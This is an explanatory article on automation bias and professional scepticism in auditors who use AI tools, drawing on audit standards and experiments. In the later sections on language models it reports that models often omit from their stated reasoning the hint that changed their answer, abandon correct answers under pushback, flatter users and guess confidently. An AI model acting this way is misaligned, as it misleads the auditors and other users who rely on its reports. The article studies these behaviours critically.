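# Automation bias and professional scepticism when auditors rely on AI outputs

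## Audit evidence, professional scepticism and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when reasoning or contrary information casts doubt on it. Psychologists first described it among aircraft crews. It matters in auditing because auditors now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, select items for testing, draft working papers and propose conclusions. Auditing standards still require them to question evidence and obtain enough of it before reaching a conclusion. An auditor who accepts a wrong output without questioning it may sign a conclusion that lacks adequate evidence. Rejecting a good output is also a mistake, because the auditor loses useful evidence or spends time that riskier areas needed.

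### What an auditor needs before concluding

In a financial statement audit, an independent auditor examines the accounts prepared by an organisation's management and gives an opinion on whether they follow the applicable accounting rules in all material respects. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The opinion rests on many smaller conclusions, such as that the stock in a warehouse exists or that the revenue from a group of contracts falls in the right year.

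The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries adopt or adapt. The standard on the auditor's overall objectives, IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* (the publisher is the International Federation of Accountants), requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are in fact materially misstated, and it depends on three things: how prone an item is to misstatement (inherent risk), how likely the organisation's own controls are to miss the misstatement (control risk), and how likely the auditor's procedures are to miss it as well (detection risk). Textbooks often write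 this as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and will tolerate an audit risk of 4%. Her procedures can then miss a material misstatement at most 10% of the time. If they depend on a tool that actually misses 30%, audit risk is 12%, three times what she intended, and she has no reason to notice. These figures are only illustrative, since IFAC's standard treats risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

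Auditors reduce the risk by obtaining sufficient appropriate audit evidence, which means enough relevant and reliable evidence to support their conclusions. The Irish regulator's edition of the evidence standard, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), defines sufficiency as the measure of the evidence's quantity and appropriateness as the measure of its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of misstatement is higher, and less when the evidence is better. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the point at issue. A bond certificate, for example, is direct evidence that the bond exists, but it does not necessarily establish who owns it or what it is worth. Reliability depends on the evidence's source, its nature and the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it.

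Two rules in that standard matter a good deal for AI. First, more evidence may not make up for poor evidence, so a hundred pages of AI-generated analysis do not necessarily outweigh one signed contract. Second, when evidence from different sources conflicts, or the auditor doubts the reliability of some information, IAASA requires her to decide what further or different procedures will resolve the matter, rather than simply choose the source she prefers. She also cannot use her own expertise to fill the gap, because IFAC does not allow professional judgement to justify decisions that the facts or the evidence do not otherwise support.

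An unsupported finding is an audit conclusion that the evidence obtained does not justify. If an AI tool reports that no contract in a set contains a penalty clause, and the auditor records this as fact without checking it or having grounds to trust the tool, the finding is unsupported even if it is true.

The word "finding" has a more specific meaning in public-sector and internal audit, where the auditor often reports on whether a programme or process works as it should. By convention, such a finding has four elements: the criterion (what should happen), the condition (what does happen), the cause (why the two differ) and the effect (the consequence). Suppose a grants office requires a manager to approve every payment (criterion). The auditor finds no approval for 14 of 60 payments (condition), traces this to a software change that removed the approval screen (cause), and establishes that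 four ineligible applicants received money (effect). Each element needs its own evidence. A tool that searches payment records might establish the condition quite well but provide no evidence of the cause.

### From preparer to signing partner

The engagement team is the people who carry out a particular audit, from junior staff to the partner who signs. A junior member usually performs a procedure and records in a workpaper what she tested, found and concluded. A more experienced colleague reviews the workpaper and may send it back with questions. The engagement partner directs and supervises the audit, reviews the significant matters and takes responsibility for the opinion. Under IFAC's standard, the file must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the significant judgements in it.

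Some audits also have an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team. According to the IAASB's account of how its standards treat scepticism, this reviewer evaluates the basis for the team's significant judgements from selected documents on the file. The IAASB says the reviewer does not exercise professional scepticism in the strict sense, because the term generally applies to obtaining and evaluating evidence, and the reviewer assesses how others did that. Much of the responsibility for noticing problems therefore falls on the people who handle the evidence first-hand, who are often the most junior and are also likely to be the ones using the AI tool.

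### Professional scepticism

Auditing standards require auditors to exercise professional scepticism, which IFAC defines as an attitude that combines "a questioning mind", alertness to conditions that may point to misstatement through error or fraud, and "a critical assessment of audit evidence". IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in Fraud Going Concern Standards* (2025) still uses this definition word for word.

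What the attitude amounts to in practice is less settled. Ciolek (2017), in *Professional Skepticism in Auditing and Its Characteristics*, finds the term used loosely in both standards and research, and draws on a 2009 review by the accounting scholar Mark Nelson to sort the attempts at a definition. The two main readings are neutrality and presumptive doubt. A neutral auditor assumes neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest, and lets the evidence decide. An auditor who holds to presumptive doubt assumes some degree of error or dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise. (Nelson's third category, Bayesian unbiasedness, describes an auditor who revises her beliefs exactly as far as the evidence warrants.)

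Kathy Hurtt's 2010 questionnaire, the most widely used measure of scepticism as a personal trait, fits the neutral interpretation because none of the six characteristics it measures presumes that anyone is lying. Its 30 questions cover a questioning mind, suspension of judgement, the search for knowledge, interpersonal understanding, autonomy and self-esteem.

IFAC's text also seems closer to neutrality. It lets an auditor accept records as genuine unless she has reason to believe otherwise, but she still needs persuasive evidence even if she thinks management is honest. Practitioners may lean towards presumptive doubt. In *Professional Skepticism*, an interview study in the journal of the international organisation of national audit offices, this was the most common interpretation of scepticism among Iranian auditors, some of them from the country's Supreme Audit Court. The researchers found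 participants through other participants, so the result is weak evidence about auditors in general.

The choice of reading affects how one scores an auditor who uses AI. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, point out that researchers commonly measure scepticism by higher risk assessments and a greater demand for evidence. An auditor who rejects a correct AI output and orders more testing would score as highly sceptical on that measure, even though she has misjudged the evidence on the neutral reading. Both readings were developed with the honesty of management in mind, and neither fully fits software, which can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive.

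Nelson's model, as summarised in the interview study *Professional skepticism through audit praxis*, also separates two stages: sceptical judgement, which is recognising that something may be wrong, and sceptical action, which is doing further work because of it. An auditor can exercise sceptical judgement but fail to act on it, for example by noticing an odd figure and feeling uneasy but moving on.

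### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from research in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, partly at NASA's Ames Research Center, on how flight crews use automated aids. They proposed that people use a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. They documented the resulting errors in professional pilots and students, and in both two-person crews and people working alone. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, also found the bias in both novices and experts, and linked it closely to where people direct their attention.

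The audit profession has adopted the concept of automation bias with little change. IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2021) defines it as "a tendency to favor output generated from automated systems", even where human reasoning or contradictory information raises questions about whether the output is reliable or fit for purpose. The board was writing about a wide range of software, which it calls automated tools and techniques. These include audit data analytics, which are tests that use software to analyse a client's data, with or without AI. The document also says that technology reduces some other biases, such as overconfidence and groupthink, because software is not influenced by a wish to agree with colleagues. It allows that relying too heavily on a tool can weaken scepticism, and that weak scepticism can also lead an auditor to rely on the tool.

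Mosier and Skitka's group distinguished two kinds of error, and the IAASB gives a hypothetical example that fits each. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. In the IAASB's example, an auditor testing the value of a company's timber stock takes the actual cost of the timber from the company's costing system. The costs are much higher than last year's, although she remembers from a team discussion that timber prices have been falling. She decides the system must be correct because it is highly automated and was built specifically to track these costs, so she does not investigate. If the system is wrong, her conclusion about the stock will also be wrong.

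An auditor makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. The second case concerns a garden centre, whose auditor uses a tool that extracts journal entries (individual postings in the accounts) matching any of 50 preset patterns, such as entries made at weekends. Weekend entries mean little here, because the centre opens at weekends and sales post automatically. But the centre closes in December and January, so revenue in those months would be very unusual. The auditor has to write a new routine to catch it, which she does after consulting a senior colleague. If she had run only the 50 patterns, she could have missed false revenue posted in January.

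These cases fail, or nearly fail, at different stages. The timber auditor did notice the conflict, so she reached a sceptical judgement and then let the system's reputation talk her out of sceptical action. In the garden centre, an auditor who trusted the preset list would never have reached the judgement, because nothing on her screen would have looked wrong. Omission errors are for that reason harder to see afterwards, both for a reviewer and for the person who made them. (Regulators also use "omission" for information missing from an AI output. That is a fault in the output, and it becomes an omission error when the auditor misses a problem because of it.)

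Trusting a tool is not necessarily a bias. Nobody expects an auditor to redo a spreadsheet's additions by hand. Trust is reasonable when the auditor has grounds for it that bear on the task, such as test results for that use, and stops relying on the output when something contradicts it. The timber auditor trusted the system only because it had been designed for the job, which is no evidence that it did the job properly, and she kept trusting it despite what she knew about prices. An auditor can also make a commission error without any bias, because a well-tested tool will occasionally be wrong. Relying on it is still sensible if the auditor has good grounds for doing so and sees no sign of trouble.

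The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, takes a similar position. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) accepts that staff may review a tool's outputs less extensively if the tool has consistently produced high-quality results in testing and they are trained to use it properly. Much of that testing takes place during certification, when an audit firm centrally tests and approves a tool for a stated use. The guidance also allows a firm to tolerate a higher risk of faulty output if the AI procedure would still leave audit risk lower than the alternatives would, in which case insisting on checking everything by hand could make the audit worse.

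Over-reliance here means accepting an AI output that should have been rejected or checked further. Under-reliance means discounting an output that was right, which researchers call algorithm aversion when the output is discounted because it came from an algorithm. Much of the protection against both depends on the human in the loop, a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it is in use. That person can also have automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

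### What AI does in audits in 2026

Audit firms vary in how much they use AI. In *AI – the future of audit*, Jones and Highley (2026), two lawyers writing for the firm DAC Beachcroft, report that the "Big 6" audit firms have built AI into a range of audit functions, including analysing large volumes of financial data and supporting risk assessment, while much of the wider market is waiting to see how this turns out. In *Auditor's Professional Judgement and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in External Auditing*, Tashkovski and Zdolšek (2026) relay trade-press reports that the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) had invested more than 4–5 billion US dollars in AI by the middle of the decade, and that Deloitte has added generative and agent-based tools to its audit process. The sum also covers tax and consulting, so it is a poor guide to how AI is used on any one audit.

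Most of the new tools depend on large language models, which generate text by reproducing statistical patterns in language. The simplest tool is a chatbot that answers an auditor's prompt. An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps, with some freedom to decide how. The FRC lists a model's main roles as researcher, reasoner, writer, summariser, critic and, in agentic systems only, orchestrator, which proposes how the other parts should work together.

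For automation bias, it is more useful to sort these tools by how close their output is to a conclusion. The order below is approximate.

| Use | What the auditor receives | What remains before she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up standards or past workpapers | Passages or an answer | Nearly everything |
| Summarising documents | A shorter text | Reading the source, assessing risk, testing |
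| Listing possible risks of misstatement | Candidate risks | Deciding which apply and what is missing |
| Selecting items for testing | A sample | Testing the items selected |
| Drafting a workpaper | A written account of the work | Checking the account against the evidence |
| Evaluating controls or contract terms | A proposed conclusion | Deciding whether the evidence supports it |

Two hypothetical cases in the FRC guidance illustrate the middle of this range. In one, a firm builds a tool to summarise a client's board minutes. The software divides the minutes into numbered segments, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and then merges the results, citing the segment behind each statement. The summary helps the auditor decide where to concentrate, but she must still read the minutes herself. The firm rejected a lighter review because it doubted that current models could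 produce consistently good enough summaries.

The other tool selects the revenue contracts that the auditor will test. A language model extracts passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators are simple, such as the word "refund" or a contract above a certain length. Others need evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, and the model assesses each of these with a separate prompt. Another component converts the indicators into a score, and every contract scoring above a set threshold goes into the sample. For this tool, the firm does not require anyone to check the classification of each contract. The auditor considers whether the selection fits her understanding of the business, decides on any doubtful passages the tool refers to her, and tests the contracts in the sample.

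The audit depends more on the second tool in one respect, even though its output doesn't resemble an opinion. An auditor who has to read the minutes may notice what the summary left out. Under this procedure, however, auditors give no individual attention to contracts that score below the threshold, so a wrongly low score could go unnoticed unless other revenue work, or something odd in the sample, reveals it. The firm's confidence therefore has to come largely from testing the tool beforehand.

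Tools at the far end of the scale produce output that already reads as an answer. The FRC describes one that compares a series of controls with set criteria, then combines the results into an evaluation of the whole control environment. If the prompt doesn't mention weaknesses that several controls share, the overall evaluation may be too favourable. An output's place on the scale also depends on the person using it. The guidance gives the example of an AI risk assessment that a firm intends to inform the auditor's judgement, but that the auditor treats as the conclusion.

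## Why auditors stop looking once a tool has answered

Auditors usually lose their scepticism through a series of small steps that each seem reasonable, not through a deliberate decision, and end up with a conclusion that nobody has tested. In an invented case, an auditor gives an AI tool the folder of documents for a large sale and asks which year the revenue belongs to. The tool reports December, citing a delivery note that shows the client delivered the goods on 28 December. The folder also contains an email in which the client's sales director lets the customer return the goods until the end of March. Depending on how much the customer is likely to send back, the client may have to record less revenue in December, or none.

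### From the tool's cue to no further work

Without the tool, the auditor would read the contract, the delivery note and the correspondence, and form a view as she went. The tool's report gives her a view at the start, so her remaining task seems to be to confirm it. She opens only the delivery note, because the tool cited it, sees the date and is satisfied.

The auditor may never open the sales director's email, because nothing in the tool's report points to it. Or she may open it and explain it away, reasoning that sales directors often make promises like this and that the tool processed the whole folder, so the email presumably doesn't matter. Either way she has no open question left, and so no reason to do more work. She doesn't ask the client about returns, check what came back after the year end or mention the email to her manager, and her workpaper will show a conclusion, a source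 and a tick.

Even before AI, auditors tended to stop looking once they had found support for a claim. Quadackers, in *On technology, professional judgment and auditors as social animals*, reports a 2023 conference speech by Kathryn Kadous, who studies auditors' judgement at Emory University. She said that auditors tend to treat even complex tasks as piecemeal verification: they take one assertion, look for support, tick it off and move on. They can easily miss inconsistencies between documents this way because they don't compare the documents with each other. An AI tool that supplies both the assertion and a supporting citation suits this habit well. Kadous thought technology probably offers a more neutral way of finding issues, but she left open whether auditors can make good use of what it finds.

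How hard auditors think seems to determine whether they judge an answer by its source or by the evidence. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found that auditors who gave a matter little thought relied heavily on surface cues, such as whether a specialist was human, while those who thought about it more based their decisions on the underlying evidence. Auditors who give a matter little thought don't always favour the machine. Some discount a source because it is an algorithm, which also means letting the source decide the matter before they weigh the evidence.

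Sometimes the tool has answered a different question from the one the auditor needs to settle. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* reports an experiment in which experienced auditors from one of the Big Four firms used a checklist showing whether a disclosure (an explanatory note in the accounts) contained all the required elements. Using the checklist biased their judgement of whether aggressive accounting was acceptable, although a complete disclosure does not show whether the accounting behind it is appropriate. Li's dissertation, *The human factor in the audit technology transformation*, reports a related bias among auditors who evaluate the results of full-population testing, in which software examines every transaction instead of a sample. Psychologists call this bias attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. An auditor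 might, for instance, judge the quality of the evidence by the number of transactions tested.

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, tested the early part of the sequence, where the cue replaces searching. He found that auditors were less sceptical of work done by automated tools than of the same work done by a member of the audit team. The tasks were structured ones, according to Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions*, a summary of the doctoral research that included the experiment.

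The work was the same, so its source must explain the difference. This fits Peters's prediction that auditors use a tool's cues in place of vigilant searching. The difference does not show how sceptical the auditors should have been, since a well-tested tool may deserve more trust than a colleague who is new to the client.

Peters also found that a "counterarguing mindset", in which people get into the habit of producing objections, reduced the effect of automation on scepticism. He tested whether the loss of vigilance carried over into later tasks and found no evidence that it did. If that holds, the harm is mostly limited to the automated task, although the study may have failed to detect a carry-over effect.

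### Effort, attention and past correctness

Auditors can stop looking for several reasons, and these call for different remedies. The simplest is that stopping saves effort. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey list the tendency to take the mentally easiest route among the main sources of automation bias. Once the tool has answered, reading the correspondence, which was part of the auditor's job, becomes extra work. It will most likely confirm the answer, and she must charge the hours to a budget that someone else will examine.

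Auditors may also stop looking without choosing to, because their attention is divided. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. People may even look at contradictory information and fail to take it in. An audit senior in the last week before a filing deadline faces similar demands, with client queries, junior colleagues' drafts and several tools' outputs open at once. She will give least attention to whatever seems to be running by itself. Telling her to be more sceptical may not help much if the problem is that she has too many tasks at once.

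A record of past correctness makes both causes stronger. Most outputs from a useful tool are right, so the auditor who checks them usually finds nothing, and checking begins to feel like wasted time. But experience of this sort is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose she has received 50 summaries in a row without seeing an error. If the tool actually got 6% of them wrong, the chance of a clean run would be

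0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

or roughly one in 22. Her 50 summaries therefore make an error rate much above 6% unlikely, but they cannot show that the rate is 1%. This also assumes that she would have caught every error. If she compared only ten of the summaries with their sources, she has ten results rather than 50, and a tool that fails a quarter of the time would still give her a clean run about once in 18 attempts (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

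An auditor may never find out that an AI tool's interpretation was wrong. *AI in auditing*, an article from the Dutch business university Nyenrode, quotes a contributor named Schalck, who says it is often hard to measure whether an interpretation or recommendation is objectively correct. The auditor may discover a misread contract date when the cash arrives, but may never learn that the tool read a warranty clause too generously, and will count that reading as another success for the tool.

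### Responsibility and ownership

People who share a task often do less of the checking because each expects the others to do some. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that the same can happen when people share a task with a machine. In an audit firm, the auditor also shares the task with other people. She may assume that the specialists who tested the tool would have found any serious fault, while they may have assumed that users would check its outputs. Her reviewer may assume that she compared the output with the source. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they can leave an output unchecked.

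An auditor who has doubts may keep them to herself. Quadackers describes a simulation in which 98 teams of five auditors, from juniors to partners, assessed whether an invented client could stay in business. Each member held different information. Where team members didn't feel safe to speak up, the most junior members contributed only half of the relevant items, while partners contributed as much as they did in teams where people felt safe. The simulation didn't involve software, but questioning the output of a tool that the firm has approved and the partner likes probably takes at least as much confidence as questioning a colleague.

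A separate cause is weak psychological ownership, meaning the auditor doesn't feel that the work is hers. Li, Brazel and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on this in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2023), published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2025. The participants were 173 audit seniors at four firms in the Netherlands, with an average of four and a half years' experience. Each tested the sales of one division of an invented company by estimating what sales should be, comparing the estimate with the recorded figure and deciding whether to do more testing.

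Most of them had five charts to help. Four compared the division's sales with earlier years, the budget, the industry and related accounts, and these supported the reported growth. The other chart showed non-financial measures, such as the number of customers, falling sharply. This was the red flag, because a business that is really selling more doesn't usually lose customers. Earlier research had found this mismatch in companies that committed fraud.

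The groups differed in where the charts came from. One group "developed" them by writing down what data they would use, reading that they had spent many hours collecting and checking it, and drawing one chart, which did not contain the red flag. A second group read that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. A third also received Sam's charts, with a memo on the hours and checks that had gone into them. All three groups then worked from the same five charts, while a fourth had the underlying data but no charts. To make scepticism harder, the researchers told everyone that the budget was nearly used up and the client's filing deadline was close.

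| Group | Wanted additional testing | Would pursue the red flag itself or report it to the audit manager |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The gap between 54% and 26% is large, but it comes from a sample of only 69 auditors. A rough calculation from those numbers puts the true gap anywhere between about 6 and 50 percentage points. The gap on the other measure, 37% against 21%, is even less certain, and Li and colleagues call it marginal. Even among the developers, nearly half wanted no further testing despite a red flag for fraud, and fewer than four in ten would have followed up the flag itself.

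The memo raised the share of inheritors who would pursue or report the red flag from 21% to 47%, but the rise in those who wanted more testing, from 26% to 34%, could be due to chance. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, the press release for the published article, presents the 34% as a substantial improvement. It also combines the two measures, reporting that 54% of the developers wanted more work and went to their boss or to management, whereas the working paper counts these separately. The safer reading is that a memo makes auditors more likely to raise the problem with someone, but not necessarily to test further.

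Li and colleagues found no significant difference between inheritors and developers in how many noticed the flag or in how reliable they thought the charts were, but the groups did differ in sceptical action. Inheritors also felt slightly less ownership, scoring 3.6 out of 10 against 4.7 for the developers, and a statistical analysis suggested that ownership accounted for part of the effect on testing. Both scores are low and close together, probably because "development" meant a few minutes' work and a story about hours already spent. Real development might produce a larger difference.

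Ownership explains less of the memo's effect. The working paper found a path through ownership only for inheritors who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. In this group, 55% of those with a memo would pursue or report the flag, compared with 11% of those without one. Among less empathetic inheritors, the figures were 38% and 33%. These results are fragile because they come from splitting an already modest sample in two, so a firm shouldn't conclude that memos work only on empathetic people.

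In the group without charts, 53% would have pursued or reported the flag, significantly more than the 21% of inheritors, so on this one measure inherited charts were worse than none. Auditors without charts opened the underlying data 4.4 times on average and spent 759 seconds on the information, against 2.5 times and 535 seconds for the developers, who reached a broadly similar level of sceptical action. The charts therefore seem to have saved time without much loss of scepticism when auditors felt involved in making them.

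Auditors saw a correct warning in the charts and did not follow it up. In that respect, the failure differs from the usual form of automation bias, in which people accept a false output. A firm that only worries about whether staff trust its tools too much would miss it, because the inheritors trusted the charts no more than anyone else did.

### A sophisticated tool and the partner's wishes

Auditors also respond to a tool's reputation. Koreff and Perreault (2023), in *Is Sophistication Always Better?*, note that firms may promote the sophistication of their analytic tools to overcome staff's reluctance to use them, and tested how such promotion affects judgement. According to Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, the participants were 84 external auditors recruited through one researcher's professional network. They judged whether a client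 had reasonably valued one of its business units.

The valuation supported the client's goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets. If the unit is worth too little, the client has to write the goodwill down and report a loss. Management in the case had concluded that no write-down was necessary, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistent assumptions that made the value too high.

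In one experiment, auditors learned that the engagement partner thought previous audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. All other information stayed the same. When the partner thought past audits were too sceptical and the tool was supposedly more sophisticated, auditors gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner's preference. The effect did not appear when the partner held the same view but the tool was supposedly less sophisticated.

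The effect of the tool's description also disappeared when the partner wanted more scepticism, out of concern that the team had been missing misstatements. The other partner's concern gave no such protection, so a supervisor's concern does not always protect the audit.

Koreff and Perreault explain the result by suggesting that an auditor who uses an impressive tool expects the supervising partner to think better of her if she reaches the conclusion that suits the client. Accounting Today reports that the researchers also see a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature spreads to others that may be unrelated. A tool can process data in a sophisticated way and still depend on a growth rate that management chose.

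Something similar happens with human experts. Quadackers reports an experiment by Justin Leiby, Anna Gold and Kathryn Kadous in which auditors received advice from their firm's own valuation specialist. Auditors thought a specialist with high social status was more competent, even though some of the status signals, such as playing tennis with important people, had nothing to do with competence. They knew that status affected how much they relied on the advice, but not that it affected how competent they thought the specialist was. High status also helped in one way, because it made auditors more willing to use the specialist's estimate to contradict the client. Prestige seems to give a source's conclusion more weight, which is useful only when the conclusion is right.

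The sophistication experiment is fairly small, with 21 auditors for each combination of partner and tool if the 84 were divided evenly. The partner's preference was also unusually explicit. In practice a partner may only sigh at a long list of queries, and the experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough.

### How far the experiments carry over to language models

None of these three experiments tested auditors on text from a modern language model. Li and colleagues used charts and no AI. Koreff and Perreault used an analytics tool but varied only its description, so their result concerns the tool's reputation rather than its technology. Peters studied automated tools and techniques, which Tilburg University describes as research on new technologies such as AI. But his paper dates from December 2022, only days after ChatGPT became available, and it used structured tasks where the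 right answer is comparatively easy to define.

The result on sophistication probably applies best to AI tools, because it requires only that auditors believe the tool is advanced and know what the partner wants. Firms now have good reason to describe their AI as advanced. Peters's result should apply to narrow uses, such as extracting dates from contracts. It is less certain to apply to drafted conclusions, because auditors may be warier of a tool that produces judgements than of one that matches invoices.

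AI's effect on auditors' sense of ownership is the hardest to predict. Li and colleagues expect auditors to inherit most AI-based tests from central teams, which would weaken ownership, though they also point out that AI might help by screening out false alarms, which wear down auditors' willingness to follow up. An auditor who spends half an hour refining her prompts may still feel that the result is her own work. In the experiment, ownership helped because the auditor's own charts pointed to a problem. If she had drafted a conclusion that there was no problem, ownership might make her defend it.

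Another, more basic difference is that the charts showed everyone the red flag and tested who would act on it, while a summary may leave the flag out. In the invented sale, the tool's report never mentioned the email about returns, so greater ownership of the report would not have brought the email to the auditor's attention. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how auditors respond to warnings than of what they do when a tool gives none.

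In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose experiments much closer to current practice. Junior auditors would either work on a client's allowance for loan losses themselves or prompt a generative AI system to do it. They would then answer questions about their motivation and take a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. A second experiment, with more senior auditors, would measure judgement on a later audit task and test whether ranking a list of intrinsic motivators beforehand offsets any harm. Holmstrom and Peters predict that automation reduces auditors' sense of control, competence and connection with colleagues, so that they care less about the next task as well. The proposal reports no results, and Peters's earlier experiment found no spillover of lost vigilance, though motivation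 could behave differently.

Audit firms seem fairly confident that they can manage such effects. In a qualitative study of AI tools in audit work, Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed that firms were prepared to deal with automation bias and complacency through measures such as controlled deployment. But these preparations do not show how auditors behave under deadline pressure, and the experiments suggest that small details of a tool's history and presentation can matter.

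### What language models add

Reviewers have long used the quality of writing as a clue to whether the writer understood the subject. A junior who doesn't understand a lease tends to write a vague or muddled paragraph about it, so the reviewer asks questions. A language model writes just as smoothly when it has misrepresented the lease, so the auditor loses that clue and may not realise she used to depend on it.

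*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measured this kind of misplaced confidence in the general public. Participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated accuracy when given the models' ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models' internal probabilities, which an auditor normally does not see, were a better guide than the explanations. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect those probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

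Language models sound confident partly because of how developers train and test them. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and guessing would beat "I don't know" only when *p* exceeded one half.

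OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on short factual questions. One, o4-mini, was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and declined to answer 1% of the questions. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time and declined 52% of the questions. The second is much safer for an auditor, even though the two were right about equally often, because a refusal gives her a reason to go back to the evidence and a confident wrong answer doesn't. The questions were chosen to be hard to answer from memory, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often a tool that works from a client's documents would be wrong.

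An auditor who is unsure of a model's answer can ask for its reasons. She may assume these describe how the model reached the answer, but they don't always do so. Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer in the prompt, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

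The reasons a tool gives for its answer are useful if the auditor treats them as claims to check. She can verify, for example, that "the client delivered on 28 December". But a coherent explanation can feel like a second piece of evidence even though it comes from the same source as the answer. Asking another AI system to confirm the answer may not solve this. Schalck warns in the Nyenrode article that using AI to validate AI risks creating a closed system in which errors become hard to detect.

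Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) challenged three widely used models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave up a right answer for a wrong one in about 15% of cases and moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44%, so pushing back can still help. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) examined advice on personal conflicts. The 11 models it tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and participants trusted the more agreeable responses more. None of these tests involved auditors, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the percentages should not be read as rates for current audit tools.

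This kind of agreement is a particular problem in audits because an auditor often has a preferred answer before she asks. The prompt "Confirm that this revenue belongs in December" reveals the answer she wants. A more neutral prompt would be "Which documents in this folder could change the year of this revenue?" If the partner has complained that last year's team was too sceptical, she may choose the first wording without thinking about it. The model's agreement will then look to her like an independent opinion, though it may be little more than a restatement of the partner's preference.

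## When auditors discount AI output, and how to measure appropriate reliance

Auditors sometimes make the opposite mistake and rely too little on AI. One cause of this under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which seems hard to reconcile with automation bias. In the main experiments on the subject, auditors' distrust of AI favoured the client, even though distrust may look safer than too much trust.

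### The same evidence from a person and from a machine

In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested whether auditors treat evidence differently when it comes from their own firm's AI. The working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 audit seniors from the Big Four firms, who had four years' experience on average. They audited an invented bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the allowance was too low and that the bank had therefore overstated its earnings by $28 million.

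The disagreement was about collateral, the property that secures the loans. The higher its value, the less the bank has to set aside. Some auditors read that management had updated the values in a structured way, with detailed market data. But management had chosen the data, and used only the two most aggressive of the three price indices the audit firm had looked at. Other auditors read that management had relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts, who used a variety of methods. Management's figures were the same in both cases.

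The researchers also varied whether the audit firm's evidence came from its in-house valuation specialists or from an AI system called Amadeus. The reports were identical, and the case described both sources as equally accurate and approved by the firm. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figure.

| How management reached its figure | Average adjustment, human specialists | Average adjustment, AI system |
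|---|---|---|
| Structured, with market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured, with staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

Fully accepting the firm's evidence would have meant a $28 million adjustment. When management's process was structured, auditors adjusted by 71% of that amount if the evidence came from human specialists, but only 40% if it came from the AI. The difference in the other row could easily be due to chance.

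Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when the process was structured, whichever source their own firm had used. But this higher rating reduced their adjustments only when the firm's contradictory evidence came from AI. So auditors gave up the AI's evidence more readily when the client's was persuasive, even though the AI did not change how they judged the client's evidence. A structured process is a weak reason to do that, because management can bias the result by choosing which indices to include.

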